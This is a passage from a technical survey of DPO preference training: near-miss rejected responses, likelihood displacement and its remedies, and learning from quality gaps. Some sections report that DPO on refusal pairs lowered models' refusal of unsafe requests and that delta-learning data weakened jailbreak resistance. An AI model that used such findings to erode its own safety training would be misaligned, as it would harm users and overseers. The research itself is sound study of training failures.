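In a smaller experiment, a large reward model labelled solutions in place of humans. Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing mainly convincing wrong solutions to label was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. This is strong evidence that near misses help a model find errors. But the model that wrote the solutions didn't learn from these labels, so the result doesn't show that training on near misses makes a model write fewer of them.

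Later work uses the same kind of selection to improve the writing. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) samples several solutions from a model and scores them with a separate checker. It then rejects wrong solutions that were nearly correct and that the model was confident about. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) also selects near misses, but doesn't train the model to make them less likely. Instead, a stronger model finds the first mistake in each, and the smaller model trains on a good example written to address it. This avoids the risks of negative training, but requires a stronger model that can find the mistake.

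Researchers can also train a model to produce plausible errors. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to get well-reasoned solutions with wrong conclusions. Their errors are mostly false facts, misapplied theorems and wrong definitions within an otherwise coherent argument, while wrong solutions collected by ordinary sampling more often contain obvious flaws in logic. DPO brought larger improvements when the plausible solutions were used as the rejected responses. The paper attributes this to deeper mathematical understanding, which is possible, but the difference in error types doesn't establish it. A model could improve at solving problems by learning which theorems to use, without getting better at spotting a misused theorem in someone else's proof.

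### Small edits and broken rules

Another way to get a close pair is to repair a bad answer. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 improve answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct while changing as little as possible. The original answer became the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. They compared these pairs with others in which GPT-4 had written an answer from scratch, so both sets drew on the stronger model's abilities. Training on the revisions gave better results. With a loss related to DPO, it raised the score of the model's written answers on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions, by 7.65 points. The comparison suggests that the closeness of the pairs contributed to this gain, along with GPT-4's help.

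Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, tested several kinds of near miss on visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some hidden rule has changed them, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. They trained three models with DPO after ordinary fine-tuning. The chosen response was always the correct grid, and they made the rejected grids at three levels:

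- They altered the correct grid directly, for example by shifting everything, thickening or thinning the shapes, or changing a few squares at random.
- They reversed a common operation in the program that solves the puzzle, then ran the altered program to produce a wrong grid.
- They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each puzzle's rule to be as close as possible to its opposite.

The grids made by changing the rule should teach the most about rules. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved on ARC-AGI-1, the only benchmark where all three levels could be used. The average gains are calculated from the published results.

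| Rejected grids | Llama-3.2-3B | Minitron-8B | Qwen3-4B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 59.4 | 71.3 | 96.3 | – |
| Random changes to squares | 61.5 | 71.4 | 96.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered shapes | 60.8 | 71.9 | 97.0 | 0.9 |
| Reversed operation | 60.3 | 72.4 | 96.8 | 0.8 |
| Rule rewritten for 400 puzzles | 59.6 | 72.0 | 97.0 | 0.6 |

Random changes worked as well as reversing an operation in the rule. The average gains were only two to four of the benchmark's 400 puzzles, too few to rank the methods. But the results don't suggest that a rejected grid has to break the rule in a meaningful way. It may only need to be nearly identical to the correct grid, or DPO may help somewhat with almost any wrong grid. Yang and colleagues didn't test obviously bad grids, such as ones filled with random colours, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

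The reported average gain of 2.48 points across three models and six benchmarks counts only the best-performing kind of rejected grid for each pairing of model and benchmark. On the five benchmarks where all the direct alterations were possible, each kind of alteration produced an average gain of between 1.7 and 2.0 points.

*DIARC* is unusual in measuring separately how well a model writes answers and how well it judges them. The full system generates many candidate grids, then uses the model's own scores to choose among them. After DPO, it solved 4.6 more puzzles per benchmark on average. About 2.2 of these came from generating correct grids it had missed before, and 2.4 from choosing correct grids it had already been generating but not choosing.

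The improvement in writing depended on the search, though. When the models answered ARC-AGI-1 puzzles directly, without extra training on each puzzle or a search through candidates, DPO raised two of the three benchmark scores by 0.25 points each, or one puzzle, and left the third unchanged. The improvement in judging was seen only in the scores the model gave to grids, since nobody asked it whether a grid was right.

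### Blaming the right step

A near miss is mostly correct, so a penalty on the whole response also falls on steps that deserve no blame. Working out which part of an answer caused its success or failure is known as credit assignment. DPO handles part of this problem automatically when two responses begin the same way. Call the shared opening c, the rest of the chosen response a and the rest of the rejected response b. Then

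log π(c, a | x) − log π(c, b | x) = log π(a | x, c) − log π(b | x, c)

The opening's log-likelihood appears in both terms and cancels, as does its log-likelihood under the reference model. For the baker's near miss, DPO therefore puts no net push on the multiplication or on setting up the subtraction, and it contrasts the two responses only from the error onward.

After that, the cancellation is only partial. The near miss continues with "so 47 rolls remain", and DPO pushes down the probability of each of those words in a context that already contains the mistake. A consistent writer who has written "96 − 59 = 47" should repeat 47, so penalizing the repeat teaches nothing about subtraction. DPO also pushes up the probability of the matching words after "37" in the chosen response, but the two updates cancel only to the extent that the network treats the two contexts alike.

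Near misses that models write themselves usually differ from the chosen response much earlier. Suppose the rejected solution is "Each tray holds 8 rolls, so 12 trays hold 96. Taking away 59 leaves 47." It makes the same single error, but its wording differs from the correct solution from the first word. If it has 20 correct tokens with an average probability of 0.7, a plain penalty on log p lowers their scores by an average of 0.3 times the step size each, or 6 times the step size in total. It lowers the score of the wrong "47" by only 0.89 times the step size. Nearly nine tenths of the direct reduction therefore applies to correct tokens.

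Enough data can correct for this. In Pan and colleagues' formula, only the ratio between chosen and rejected frequencies matters. A correct multiplication that appears equally often in both sets has a ratio of one, so the pushes on it balance out over many pairs. The wrong subtraction appears almost only in rejected responses, so it is still pushed down. Aligned pairs provide the same contrast in a single example, which is probably one reason small edits are efficient.

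Step-level pairs build in this alignment. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) put the correct steps before the first error into the prompt, then compared a correct next step with a wrong one. About 10,000 such pairs raised the accuracy of models with more than 70 billion parameters by almost three points on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that tests solving problems rather than finding errors. By the equation above, moving a shared opening into the prompt doesn't change the DPO loss. The benefit comes from making both responses branch at the same point and stopping them before the consequences of the error accumulate.

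Masking is a more direct solution. It leaves selected tokens out of the loss, though the model still reads them as context. To teach formatting, some developers pair responses that have the same reasoning but different formatting, and mask everything except the formatting so that DPO doesn't penalize valid reasoning in the rejected response. For the baker's near miss, a mask would keep only the first "37" and the first "47" in the loss.

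To write that mask, someone has to know where the error is. Developers who damaged a good solution themselves know which step they changed, and formatting is easy to locate by rule. In a model's own failed solution, a labeller or another model has to find the first mistake, and masking the wrong part would make training penalize a correct step instead of the mistake. Even when the pair is perfectly aligned, DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one.

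## Why can a close pair make the good response less likely too?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can keep falling while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's likelihood falls by a larger factor. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and defines it as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

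### What the loss leaves open

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the DPO loss doesn't determine how likely the responses in the data should be. A model that has reached the lowest possible loss would keep that loss if the probability of every response in the data for some prompt were halved and the freed probability went to any other responses, whether better answers or gibberish. The implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses would fall by the same amount, so the margin between them wouldn't change.

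This explains why DPO permits displacement, but not why it happens. Making the chosen response less likely never improves the loss by itself, and every update includes a push to make that response more likely. For its probability to fall, something else has to push it down harder.

### Two pushes on shared parameters

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the downward push to the parameters that both responses share. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest, and let g⁻ be the same for the rejected response. DPO moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻. For a small step,

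- log π(y⁺ | x) changes by about C (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)
- log π(y⁻ | x) changes by about C (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

C is a positive number that combines the step size, β and the DPO weight. ‖g⁺‖ is the length of g⁺, and the dot product g⁺·g⁻ is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions.

The chosen response becomes less likely if the dot product exceeds ‖g⁺‖². A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so this can happen only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues found that it often does. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, both responses can become more likely instead. This happened in one of their runs on a summarization dataset. It would be a problem if the aim were to stop a model from giving dangerous answers.

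A made-up example with two pairs of responses shows why close pairs are risky. Each gradient has two components, C is 1, and the chosen response has the same gradient in both pairs.

| | Looser pair | Closer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen gradient | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Rejected gradient | (4, 3) | (4, 0.5) |
| Change in chosen log-likelihood | −3 | −3 |
| Change in rejected log-likelihood | −13 | −4.25 |
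| Widening of the gap | 10 | 1.25 |

The chosen response loses the same amount in each case, but the closer pair's gap widens by only an eighth as much. Widening that gap by 10 would take eight such steps, and if the gradients stayed the same, the chosen response would lose 24 instead of 3. DPO reduces a pair's weight only as its gap widens, so training keeps pushing the closer pair apart for longer.

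Training on a pair can make the good response less likely when the two responses are similar but not identical and the rejected one has a stronger effect on the parameters they share. If the responses were identical, their gradients would cancel and the parameters would not change.

### Training "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which each response is a single token. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, the unembedding W_z, and the token's score is the dot product W_z·h.

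If training could adjust each score separately, raising the chosen token's score and lowering the rejected token's would always make the chosen token more likely. But every token's score depends on the same h. DPO moves h along W⁺ − W⁻, the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings, so the score of every token z changes in proportion to

W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻)

Suppose the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" differ only on a scale of how negative a word's meaning is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Then W⁺ − W⁻ is −1. The table shows one step of size 1 that trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". A token's log-probability changes by approximately the change in its score minus the probability-weighted average of all the score changes. That average is −0.85 here.

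| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | +1 | +1.85 |
| No | 0.85 | −1 | −0.15 |
| Never | 0.05 | −2 | −1.15 |

The step widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 1, as it should. But it does this by making the answer less negative, so "No" becomes less likely and "Yes" gains the most.

Razin and colleagues' theorem gives the general rule. The chosen token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

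W⁺·W⁻ + Σ π(z | x) W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻), summed over every other token z

The first term measures how similar the chosen and rejected unembeddings are. The second is large if the unembeddings of already likely tokens point in the direction of the update. Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the chosen token's probability up, so displacement occurs only when the shift in h outweighs this effect.

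Razin and colleagues tested this in real models, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give the chosen answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
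|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

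The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space, so shifting probability to them is harmless if they match the chosen answer. The largest fall in the chosen token's probability in the table, for Llama-3-8B, came from training the model to prefer "Yes" to its opposite. In these experiments, the similarity in meaning between the two tokens affected where the lost probability went more than how much was lost. When the rejected token meant almost the same as the chosen one, some of the probability went to the opposite answer.

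Razin and colleagues found displacement with one prompt and one-token answers, and also in models that had skipped the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. So displacement doesn't require any of the three things other researchers had blamed for it, which were long responses, interference between many training examples, and the fine-tuning.

### Scoring whole responses

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position, and Razin and colleagues' theorem for this case compares all of them. Each dot product between two positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. The coefficients are mostly positive in practice, so Razin and colleagues set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

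CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is the similarity between the two sums, minus the similarity of the chosen response's sum to itself. It has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it requires running the model over the data once, without training.

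An exact copy scores zero, so a high score doesn't simply mean that two texts are nearly the same. A pair scores above zero only if H⁻ extends further than H⁺ in the direction of H⁺. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the dot products between different responses' hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. A length-normalized version uses averages instead of sums.

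To check whether CHES predicts displacement, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by CHES score. They took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each set separately. On UltraFeedback, the order of the sets by score matched their order by displacement perfectly in every model they tested. The probability of the chosen responses fell most in the sets with the highest scores and rose in the sets with the lowest.

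### Is similar wording to blame?

An earlier explanation was that the two responses were worded too similarly. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues observed in *Smaug* (2024) that chosen responses became less likely when the edit distance between the two responses was small. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Razin and colleagues repeated their ranking test with edit distance and found that it didn't predict displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in almost every set, and the few decreases were minor.

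This is good evidence that edit distance is a poor guide for ordinary preference data. It is weaker evidence about deliberate edits, because UltraFeedback's responses come from different models answering the same prompt, so few of its pairs are likely to resemble a correct solution with one number changed. CHES's advantage may also come partly from length. Razin and colleagues compared it with edit distance and with the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, but not with the difference in length alone.

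*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes displacement to similar responses, and gives some extreme examples from UltraFeedback. In one pair, the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female." In another, both correctly say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen answer only adds that Dan is the protagonist. The identical pair can't cause displacement under DPO, because its two pushes cancel exactly. The pair about Dan is more of a concern, since its rejected response is a false negative, a correct answer that training may make less likely.

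### Other proposed causes

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rejected response dominates the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, a small decrease in the rejected response's probability reduces the loss four times as much as an equal increase in the chosen one's. The imbalance grows as the rejected response becomes less likely, and the loss can approach zero even if the chosen response becomes no more likely.

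This helps explain why DPO often lowers the likelihood of the rejected response much more than it raises that of the chosen one. However, the two pushes have equal weight when we measure them in log-likelihoods, as Yuan and colleagues do. The imbalance alone therefore can't make the chosen response less likely, and the explanation must also involve parameters that the two responses share.

Kim and colleagues emphasize the effect of other pairs in the data. When they took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to responses in different pairs being related in meaning, so that an update for one pair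 affects the responses in another.

Razin and colleagues' experiments with "No" and "Never" show that training on a single pair can make the chosen response less likely, so interference between pairs isn't the whole explanation. Their theory does allow other pairs to make this drop worse, most obviously when the chosen response to one prompt is the rejected response to another.

Broader coverage doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses an example with three responses and unlimited comparisons between them. In this example, DPO can learn either the intended preference or its opposite, depending on how often each pair appears in the data.

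### Training a model to refuse

Catastrophic displacement isn't limited to one-word answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse even more of them. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, they sampled two answers from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They chose refusals over other answers and used a reward model to break ties. DPO had the opposite of the intended effect:

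| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but rates fell by similar amounts on prompts that Razin and colleagues had kept out of training. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

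For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of both, and answers that complied with the request became more likely. The refusal rate also fell when training used only pairs in which both answers were refusals or neither was.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. This prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more.

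This is strong evidence that close pairs can do serious damage, but weaker evidence about near misses. A near miss contains a real error, whereas the rejected response in a pair of refusals is a false negative. Which refusal was preferred hardly mattered, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. The filter also tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which a developer could have selected from the judge's labels without computing CHES.

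On-policy safety pairs don't always have this effect. In *More is Less*, attacks succeeded least often, on average, against the models trained on the best and worst of their own answers. Picking answers from the two ends of a ranking may leave fewer pairs in which both are equally good refusals.

### Pulling the chosen response up

The most direct remedy is to add the supervised loss on the chosen response, −α log π(y⁺ | x), to the DPO loss. The developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron both did this, according to *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024).

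Cho and colleagues object that the added term can outweigh DPO's own loss. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the term pushes up the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and its push doesn't weaken as the margin grows. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. With the added term, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100%, and the model moved far from the reference model. Such long training exaggerates the problem, but it shows which way the term pushes the model.

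DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty only if the chosen response falls below its starting probability. With r⁺ and r⁻ as the implicit rewards, its loss is

L = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ − λ max(0, −r⁺) )

When r⁺ is positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. In a toy problem with four possible responses per prompt, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but hardly raised it, and some responses outside the data still became more likely. DPO-Positive did better in their language-model experiment, where the chosen responses became more likely and the model stayed close to the reference model.

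### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), limits how much lowering the rejected response's probability can improve the loss. It replaces that probability in the loss with a mixture of the response's current and original probabilities, in equal parts by default. Even if the current probability falls to zero, the mixture is still half the original. Lowering the rejected response can therefore widen the gap by at most log 2, or about 0.69, and widening it further requires raising the chosen response's probability. For a dataset with a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability if the loss falls at every step.

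The push also fades quickly. Once the rejected response is 20 times less likely than it was originally, the mixture has cut the push on its log-likelihood to less than a tenth of its initial strength. That may be enough for the baker's near miss, where a twentyfold reduction would lower the probability of "47" from 0.11 to about 0.005.

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters.

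| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO came first on all three, but by at most a point. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the order of the other methods could easily change if the runs were repeated.

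Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1. They prove that one step of DPO-Shift leaves the chosen response more likely than one step of DPO does when the gradients for the two responses point in similar directions. For Llama 3-8B, the gradients did so in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. But DPO-Shift usually leaves a smaller margin between the two responses, and a lower f strengthens both effects.

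With f at 0.95, perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. But on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored the models' answers out of 10, Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 with the same setting, slightly below its 6.51 after DPO. It scored highest, 6.74, with f at 0.9, and only 6.12 with f at 0.5. Making the chosen responses much more likely therefore didn't reliably improve the model's own answers.

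DPO-Shift also did little in Mouiche and Bahi's experiments on Pythia-410M, where the chosen responses fell by 10.6, only slightly less than under DPO. Under Cal-DPO, which pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, the chosen responses rose by 1.0, although the gap between chosen and rejected responses widened by only 7.8 instead of 14.5.

### Changing the penalty for drift

Displacement can happen even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes drifting away from the reference model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. If t is a response's current probability divided by its original probability, the response's share of the penalty is proportional to t log t, which is lowest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than 1.

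This causes no trouble if the penalty covers every possible response, since the probabilities must still add up to one. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a goal that penalizes drift only for responses in the data. The best model under that goal gives each of those responses at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. This bound guarantees a drop of only 1 in log-likelihood, so it doesn't by itself explain the drops of more than 10 in some experiments.

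Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest when t is 1. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries.

| Epochs of training | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

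SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the original model. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so it might do better with tuning. Displacement was milder but still occurred. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch continued to do so in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty must reach its minimum at t = 1 or above to avoid the problem they identify, but they don't prove that this is enough.

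### When a fall does no harm

The baker's correct solution has a log-likelihood of −9, so the model writes it word for word about once in 8,000 attempts. Nearly all of the model's correct answers are worded differently. If this solution becomes 20 times less likely but other correct solutions gain the probability it loses, the model still solves the problem just as often. If "No", which starts with a probability of 0.85, also became 20 times less likely, most of the model's answers would change.

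Shi and colleagues found that some displacement may accompany better results. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses at various settings, and had a reward model compare their answers with those of other models. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood didn't consistently win more often. A curve fitted the relationship with about a quarter less error than a straight line, which is consistent with an intermediate likelihood being best. Models with a higher likelihood tended to recall facts better, while those with a slightly lower one tended to give more varied answers and perform better on new prompts. But the runs also differed in their losses and settings, so the likelihood itself may not have caused these differences.

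They also identified two warning signs that displacement has gone too far. Both concern the ten most likely next tokens:

- Their probabilities become less evenly spread. This suggests that tokens from outside the chosen response have overtaken those in it, much as in the squeezing effect.
- Their total probability falls. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch languages in the middle of an answer.

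### The cost of teaching with near misses

When the pair is close, keeping the chosen response from becoming less likely slows the model more in learning to tell the two responses apart. With the invented gradients from earlier, DPO-Shift with f at 0.75 keeps the chosen response's log-likelihood steady for both pairs. The looser pair's gap widens by 6.75 per step, compared with 10 under DPO, and the closer pair's gap widens by only 0.19, compared with 1.25. With a supervised term just strong enough to have the same effect, the gap widens by 9 for the looser pair and 0.25 for the closer one. The closer pair's gap grows so little because a step towards the chosen response also makes a similar rejected response more likely.

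The drawback of filtering out similar pairs is that it could remove the only examples of the error a developer wants to correct. Discarding most of the refusal pairs did little harm, because a model could learn little from a preference between two refusals, but near misses with checked answers are more valuable. It would make more sense to remove false negatives first, then check during training whether correct answers as a group are becoming more likely. This requires sampling new answers and checking them, because the chosen response's log-likelihood can't show it by itself.

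Training on close pairs can still help, as Step-DPO's gains in mathematics show, but a margin-based loss may be the wrong way to use the closest ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such pairs can provide useful local information even when they are unsuitable for that kind of loss. Its method looks for small changes to the model that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely, a stricter requirement than widening the gap between them.

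## Does the quality of the rejected response matter in practice?

A model soon stops learning from rejected responses that are word salad, and training on pairs of very similar responses can make good answers less likely. Most preference data lies between these extremes, with a readable rejected response that is worse than the chosen one. In 2025, two research groups tested how much worse it should be. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but their results agree more closely. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the quality of the rejected one may matter little. Geng and colleagues concluded that learning depends mainly on the gap in quality between the two responses, so even a mediocre chosen response is useful if the rejected one is worse.

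### Varying one side at a time

Pan and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected five answers from various language models, scored them with a reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO on different combinations of these answers.

Scores changed most on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with fixed reference answers and the score is adjusted for answer length. The other benchmarks were GSM8K, IFEval, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The averages in the last column are calculated from the published results.

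| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |

Changing the rejected response moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7, even though the rejected responses varied more in quality. The reward model's average score differed by 5.3 points between the worst and high answers used as rejected responses, and by 4.0 points between the low and best answers used as chosen responses. Per point of reward, changing the chosen response had about five times the effect.

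The difference is smaller on the average of all five benchmarks, where the rejected response accounts for 2.3 points and the chosen one for 4.4. On UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all rose each time the rejected response got worse, though the effect was small. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend, which is true of their other dataset, Open Assistant 2, where AlpacaEval 2 scores varied only between 19.2 and 20.9.

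Improving the chosen response also widens the gap, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of better chosen responses from the effect of a wider gap. Pan and colleagues also tested changing only the rejected responses. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points of reward this way added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. With a different set of chosen responses, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added only 0.8. When they instead raised the reward of the chosen responses by 2.2 points and kept the gap at about 3.5, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 8.7.

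They also fine-tuned the model on the best responses alone. It scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and averaged 61.6 on the five benchmarks. Adding a rejected response to each of these improved the average by between 0.3 and 2.6 points, depending on how bad the rejected response was. When a developer already has very good answers, training the model to imitate them provides most of the benefit.

### Learning from two weak answers

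Geng and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which the chosen responses are no better than what the model can already write. Their delta learning hypothesis is that training on some pairs can still teach the model to write better responses than the chosen ones, even when fine-tuning on the chosen ones alone wouldn't help or would do harm.

In a first test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained only on UltraFeedback responses from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected when a model imitates weaker ones. DPO on both the chosen and rejected responses raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

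In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with the number of sections with bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 such sections per answer, and they trained it on answers with two or three.

| Training | Sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
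| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards writing three sections. DPO trained it to favour more sections, and it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. No training example had more than three sections, so the model must have extrapolated the difference between chosen and rejected responses well beyond the data. In the feature-weight account given earlier, training raised the weight on the number of headings, and that weight also applies to an answer with eighty headings.

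This shows that the contrast between two responses can teach a model something neither response contains. It also shows the danger, since a pair indicates a direction but not where to stop. Adding a third section to a response with two may well improve it, but a response with eighty-one sections is useless.

### Matching a much more expensive dataset

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on ordinary post-training. They started with the same model as Pan and colleagues, which comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training language models. The original Tülu 3 preference data includes answers from models with more than 70 billion parameters, and having GPT-4o judge them cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced both the answers and the judgments with pairs of answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

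Training on these pairs raised the model's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it agreed 80.5% of the time with the rule that the larger model's answer is better, and training on its labels gave 62.9. The same recipe raised a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B, from 50.0 to 55.0.

The 3-billion-parameter model was weak only on average, though. It scored 57.5 overall, about the same as the model in training, but it did better on seven of the eleven benchmarks, including MATH, where it scored 63.1 against 31.2. Those seven benchmarks account for about 85% of the total improvement, so some of the improvement may have come from learning from good examples in the usual way.

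IFEval provides cleaner evidence. Training raised the model's score from 71.3 to 78.6, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 64.0. Training on pairs from two small Llama models raised GSM8K accuracy from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the better of the two scored only 75.7%. Imitating the chosen answers is unlikely to explain these gains alone.

Safety was an exception. The average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so on this measure the rejected answers came from the better model. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the choice of prompts probably explains part of the drop. Still, a larger model's answers can be worse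 in some ways, and a model trained on them with DPO can pick up those weaknesses.

### Why a difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that this kind of learning can work in logistic regression, a much simpler setting than a language model. A classifier gives each point one of two labels, depending on which side of a flat boundary it falls on, and a vector θ sets the boundary's direction. An unknown vector θ* gives the correct labels. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, the classifier's error rate is the angle between θ and θ*, divided by 180 degrees.

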